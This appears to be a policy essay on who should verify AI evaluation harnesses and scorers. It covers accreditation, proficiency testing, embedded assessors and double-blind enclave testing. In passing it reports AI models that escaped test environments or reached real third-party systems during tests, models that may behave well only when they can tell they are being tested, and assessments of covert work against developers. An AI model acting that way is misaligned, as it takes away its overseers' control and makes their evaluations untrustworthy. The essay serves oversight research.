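An outsider can test a model with software that nobody has verified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during tests built by an outside partner, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. An evaluator with no stake in any model could also record false passes, as Chen did with τ-bench. Rerunning the seller's software doesn't verify it either, because the rerun repeats any bugs.

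Verification doesn't require a model. ComtradeBench tested its own scorer by submitting invented records, which the scorer accepted. A verifier needs the scoring code, the tasks, the reference solutions and some saved transcripts, but not the model's weights or early access to an unreleased model. A company that keeps outsiders away from its models for security reasons could still let them verify its harness.

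Sellers can verify evaluation software themselves, and some do it well. But NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, argued in a 2024 report on AI accountability that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. It also warned that companies could be less candid in their internal evaluations if pressed to make them public. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that when AI companies disclosed in 2026 that research models had broken out of their test environments, nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened.

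### Accrediting a laboratory

Other fields have checked measuring tools for decades. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from a separate accreditation body read its records, question its staff and watch them work. The body then accredits the laboratory for specific methods. The laboratory must show that each method works, estimate the uncertainty of its results and control threats to its impartiality.

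Much of this would suit AI evaluation. A laboratory accredited for marking multiple-choice tests couldn't claim accreditation for agent tests, which need quite different software. The standard also requires a laboratory to validate the software that handles its data before first use and after any change.

A note in the standard weakens that rule by allowing a laboratory to treat commercial off-the-shelf software in general use as sufficiently validated, as long as the laboratory uses it for what it was designed to do. AI laboratories shouldn't treat an open-source harness the same way just because it is popular. EleutherAI's harness is one of the most widely used, and until May 2026 it deleted bracketed text from GPQA's answers.

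Accreditation is also mainly about competence. A company's in-house laboratory can obtain it, so OpenAI could in principle have its own evaluation team accredited. A buyer would then know that the team follows sound procedures, but the team would still work for the seller.

Some parts of the laboratory system don't apply to AI evaluation at all. A laboratory can trace a weight back to the definition of the kilogram, but there is no reference quantity of "reasoning ability". A water sample also behaves the same way inside a laboratory as outside it, whereas Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model which can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests. Verifying the harness can't solve this problem, because the scorer may correctly mark behaviour that the model would never show elsewhere.

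The other obstacle is that evaluation software changes faster than accreditation bodies can assess it. Accreditation cycles last up to five years, with at least one assessment every two years. Inspect's version number had reached 0.3.271 by September 2026, which suggests roughly ten releases a month since its launch. Accrediting each release would be impractical, but an accreditation body could instead assess how a laboratory checks a new release before using it.

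### Sending everyone the same sample

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories, which measure it with their usual methods. The organiser then compares each result x with an assigned value X:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z below −3 or above 3 means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

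For evaluation software, the sample could be a set of saved transcripts. Suppose an organiser sends ten evaluators the same 500 transcripts and knows that 300 of them should pass, so the correct score is 60%. If σ is set at 1 percentage point, an evaluator that reports 57% has a z-score of −3 and has to investigate.

An evaluator that reports exactly 60% might still have passed 25 bad transcripts and failed 25 good ones. Its z-score would be zero even though one in ten of its verdicts was wrong. Chemists usually return a single number for a sample, but AI evaluators can return all 500 verdicts, and the organiser should grade those instead of the total.

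Saved transcripts also stay the same, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model between one laboratory's test and the next. But transcripts can't reveal faults in the prompt or the serving setup, so the organiser would need a second exercise in which every laboratory runs the whole test on one downloadable model. This would also force evaluators to settle differences in how they run tests. For example, according to *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI averaged o3-mini's SWE-bench Verified results over four trials on a 477-task subset, while Google averaged Gemini 3's over ten trials and seems to have used the full set.

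Secret tests become less useful over time because the company hosting the model can see each question. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one AI company said it would ask outside evaluators whether it could keep records of their sessions before a release. Another offered to retain nothing on request, where technically feasible. A proficiency test of scorers mostly avoids this problem because the transcripts never go to the model that wrote them. However, a scorer that uses a hosted judge model sends every transcript to the judge's maker. The organiser can publish the set after each round and collect fresh transcripts for the next.

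### What the national institutes have done together

Joint testing by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing in AI to a proficiency test. In a pilot in November 2024, several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In February 2025, Singapore's institute led a second exercise, in which members tested two downloadable models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both people and a judge model marked the replies, and the judge model's reliability varied with the language and the type of harm. The members also found that the human markers needed clearer instructions, and that a literal translation of a prompt could miss its point in another culture.

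The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The members said they were mainly studying how to run such tests and were less concerned with how the models scored.

That was a sensible way to begin, because laboratories need a common method before anyone can grade them. But nobody set correct verdicts in advance and graded the institutes against them, as a proficiency test would require. The institutes therefore learned that their markers and judge models disagreed, but not which of them were wrong.

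### How NIST tests forensic tools

Police investigators copy a suspect's hard disk before examining it, and a court needs to know that the copying software works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such tools in its Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme. NIST writes requirements for each type of tool and asks the public to comment on them. It turns the requirements into test cases, prepares disks with known contents and runs a specific version of the tool on them. The vendor can review the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it. The report describes each failure and the test case in which it occurred, and readers decide whether the failure matters for their work.

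This is the best of the three models for evaluation software because it already consists of testing programs on known inputs. Some of its tests are nearly identical to those used on evaluation software. To check a device that is supposed to prevent changes to a disk, a tester can compare hashes of the disk from before and after the test, as Chen did with τ-bench's database.

Scorers are hard to test because reviewers often can't agree whether a coding fix is correct, whereas everyone can agree on what is on a prepared disk. Test cases for a scorer should therefore start with transcripts whose correct score is undisputed, such as one where the agent did nothing. The report should list disputed transcripts separately, with several people's verdicts beside the scorer's.

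NIST doesn't have enough staff to test every tool itself, so its Federated Testing scheme gives forensic laboratories the materials to run the tests and share the reports. A similar kit for an evaluation harness could contain prepared agents, transcripts with agreed verdicts and a few deliberately broken scorers. The harness's owners could run it on every release.

### What the rules require so far

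NIST has not set up such a programme for AI harnesses. Its January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign it. For models that could pose systemic risks, it calls for qualified outside evaluators to take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time, notes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The code also calls for evaluations to be reproducible. Its examples of evidence include reproduction by a third party and the secure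 release of evaluation code to the EU's AI Office. A signatory can therefore have its evaluation software examined to meet this provision, but it can also choose other evidence.

MINT Research reports that Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission yearly independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These are compliance audits, so how closely an auditor examines scoring code will probably depend on what the developer has promised to do.

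### The evaluators now inside AI companies

Companies have moved faster than the law, though mostly on questions other than who verifies evaluation software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access, and likened them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

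| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What the company may do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | Anthropic's internal report on misalignment risk | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Redact anything non-public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Request redactions of confidential information |
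| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour | Request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Request redactions, and bar results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Request redactions and delays |

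OpenAI can ask any of the four to delay publication.

OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot only partly covers evaluation code. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. None of the six assignments is mainly about whether scoring code works, though Transluce's comes closest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will review the scope and quality of selected evaluations and read many transcripts from earlier runs. That is enough material to find a scorer that passes bad behaviour. The terms list evaluations, transcripts and safety documents but don't mention scoring code separately, and OpenAI decides on any request for more.

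Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing facts learned in conversations with employees unless Apollo can establish them independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal.

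NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that it doesn't have that level of access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the terms a retreat from the promise, unless OpenAI treats the pilot as a step towards something better.

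The terms also fall short of two proposals from September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" too, which could cover almost anything. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, and six weeks is a long way from continuous. (Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.)

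The heads of EleutherAI and Meridian Labs, which maintain two widely used evaluation tools, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Its five conditions cover independence, differing views, openness, retaliation and access. The letter contains no request for anyone to verify the evaluators' own software.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that access produces useful results. METR's work at Anthropic shows why access alone is not evidence.

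Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with very little access, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

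Two weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rested on far more access. The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

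So METR learned much more the second time, but readers have to take more of it on trust. Anthropic says the redactions removed information that could help other developers advance faster. That is plausible for details of how it does research, but it would be a poor reason to redact a check on a scorer, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about building a better model from the number of undeserved passes in a sample of 200. Evaluators who negotiate access should therefore ask for an unconditional right to publish error rates for the scoring software, even if they give up the right to publish other evidence.

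The October review also shows that an evaluator with only a report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. If the scores behind the report are wrong, however, the evaluator will probably not find out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. "This scorer fails agents that did nothing" would be a good first claim, since an assessor can test it in an afternoon.

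### A test that neither side can see

When an evaluator has a secret test and a company has a secret model, one of them normally has to reveal its secret to the other. If the evaluator sends its questions over the internet, the company can read them. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but this almost never happens.

In August 2026, AVERI and Google announced a "double-blind" evaluation that avoids this choice. MINT Research explains how it worked. The test ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the operator can't read it:

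1. Both sides reviewed and approved the code that the enclave would run. Parts of each side's code were trade secrets, so the design hides those parts but lets them use only a list of permitted functions, none of which can reach the network.
2. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement of which code had been loaded.
3. The encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights went into the enclave, where the model answered.
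4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the questions came from an unused reserve set belonging to the industry body MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but not a score.

The arrangement still requires a good deal of trust. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in the inspectable form, and AVERI accepted that it could not check everything. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published design. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation, so AVERI relied partly on Google to prove that the company wasn't looking inside the enclave.

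Scaling up will take more engineering, since this small model fitted on one graphics processor and the largest models need many. Encryption adds under 5% extra computing, according to Nvidia's measurements. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

Double-blind testing is a good way to keep secret tests from losing their value with use. But it doesn't verify the scorer, and it may make scoring faults harder to notice, because only AVERI saw the graded answers. A verifier could check the scorer by running prepared answers with known verdicts through the same grading code, without seeing the secret questions. The attestation shows only which code ran. To know that the test used the model customers get, an evaluator would also need a fingerprint of the weights and a way to compare it with the public service.

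### Four candidates for the job

| | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source steward | Often good towards sellers, but it checks its own code | Knows the harness best | Public code only | Low, but hard to fund | Days, if it has staff |
| Government body | Sells no models, but has national interests | High, with few staff | Can often negotiate private access | Taxpayers pay | Months for a new programme |
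| Accredited private laboratory | Depends on who pays and who chooses it | Would have to prove it | Private code, under contract | Highest per harness | Weeks |
| Buyer | Works for itself | Varies widely | The finished product and its own tasks | Falls on each buyer separately | Fast once its tests exist |

Stewards should run the known-answer controls on every release and publish the results, since they can fix the errors they find. Once someone has written the controls, a computer can run them automatically. An outside check is still needed, because a person who misread a scoring rule will probably write a control with the same misreading.

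Governments are best placed to write the shared test kit and organise proficiency rounds. They don't sell models, and laboratories in several countries would accept results more readily from a public body than from a competitor. The UK AI Security Institute would have to let somebody else test Inspect, because it owns the software. NIST already has relevant experience from testing forensic tools.

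Only private laboratories can realistically verify harnesses that companies keep secret, such as the one behind OpenAI's internal "Expert-SWE" test. No steward can read that code, and a government has too few staff to check every company's private tests. Accreditation would help, because a buyer who will never see the code needs some other reason to believe the laboratory is competent.

A buyer's own tests check whether the product works for that buyer, and they can make the seller's benchmark score nearly irrelevant to that purchase. But if a hospital tests a scheduling agent, its scorer may be no better than anyone else's, so the hospital should first check the scorer by running the test on an agent that does nothing.

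### A minimum verification report

Whoever does the work should publish enough for a reader to see what they checked. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that when a company uses an evaluation to decide whether to deploy a system, the test suite, the thresholds and the grading logic become compliance evidence that others must be able to audit. A report on that evidence can fit on two pages:

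| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Software | Version of the harness, the benchmark, the scorer and any judge model, with the settings |
| Verifier | Who did the work, who chose and paid them, and their ties to sellers |
| Known-answer controls | How many tasks they ran on, and every failure |
| Planted faults | How many faults someone planted, who planted them, and how many the checks caught |
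| Sample of verdicts | How the verifier chose the transcripts, and how many passes and fails were wrong |
| Unsettled cases | Transcripts on which reviewers disagreed or the records were incomplete |
| Limits | What the verifier didn't or couldn't check, and anything that the company redacted or delayed |
| Expiry | Which changes to the software make the report out of date |

The sample of verdicts deserves the most care, because a reader can use it to correct the score. Suppose a harness reports 80%. The verifier reads 200 randomly chosen passes and finds that 10 were wrong, then reads 200 fails and finds that 4 should have passed. The corrected score is

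0.80 × (190/200) + 0.20 × (4/200) = 0.764

or 76.4%. The standard error from reading a sample instead of every transcript is

√(0.80² × 0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.20² × 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.0125

so the corrected score is 76.4%, give or take about 2.5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because there are four times as many of them and a larger share was wrong. A verifier with time for 400 transcripts would do better to read about 300 passes and 100 fails.

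The verifier should do this separately for each model in a ranking. A scorer that gives one model 5% undeserved passes may give another 15%, as the uneven losses in Chen's audit show.

The report also needs a rule for when it expires. It stays valid if a new release changes only the documentation. If the scorer, the parser or a task changes, someone should rerun the automatic controls at once and read a new sample if any verdict differs. Someone should also read a small new sample for each new model, even if the code is the same, because the model may write answers in a format the parser has not handled before.

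### Cost, delay and shared mistakes

At ten minutes each, reading 400 transcripts takes about 67 hours. Arcadia Impact's budget for maintaining benchmarks was about £10,000 per person per month, so the reading would cost around £4,000. That is too much for a student's benchmark, but it is small compared with the roughly $52,000 it cost to run two models once through ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness at maximum effort. Long agent transcripts take more than ten minutes, and experts in medicine or cybersecurity charge more than a benchmark engineer, but a company that spends tens of thousands of dollars producing a score can still afford to check it. Everyone else can stop at the automatic controls, which cost almost nothing.

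Companies also worry that outside checks will delay a release. But most of the verification can be finished before the new model exists, because the tasks, the scorer and the controls don't depend on it. Only the review of a sample of the model's transcripts has to wait. If that review isn't finished by launch day, the company can publish the score and mark it as unverified.

The worry about standardisation is more serious. If every laboratory adopts the same certified scorer, a bug in it affects every score, and comparing laboratories won't reveal it. Proficiency tests can make this worse, because organisers sometimes take the participants' average as the correct value. If nine of ten laboratories share a faulty scorer, the tenth laboratory's correct scores will look wrong.

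An organiser can prevent this by building transcripts to be right or wrong, so that the correct verdicts are fixed beforehand. Standards should specify what a scorer must do and leave laboratories free to write their own. At least two independent scorers should stay in use for any benchmark that matters, so that differential testing remains possible. This duplicates work, and it won't be worthwhile for minor benchmarks.

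### Verifiers who need the companies they check

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

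The point about authority is correct as long as access depends on a voluntary agreement. The point about ties is harder to assess. The ties haven't stopped METR from publishing conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including the October verdict on the company's risk report, but a reader can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without them.

Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work look like contracting. Such work can be excellent, but readers shouldn't count it as an outside check.

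Verifiers can more easily be made independent of companies' money than of personal ties. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of several companies' models. MINT Research reports that AVERI's executive director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooling money from the industry, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The second idea removes the main incentive to be lenient, since a seller that can't choose its verifier can't replace a strict one. Somebody else would have to choose, most likely a government or an industry body with its own politics. The pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, suggests another partial remedy, which is for a verifier to work for several competitors so that it depends less on any one of them.

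Software verification has an advantage over most auditing because others can test the verifier. A government body could plant ten faults in a sound harness and send it to a laboratory, mixed in with the laboratory's ordinary work. The laboratory's ties to a seller would matter much less if it found nine of the faults, but a laboratory that found only three would be unreliable whatever its conflict-of-interest policy.
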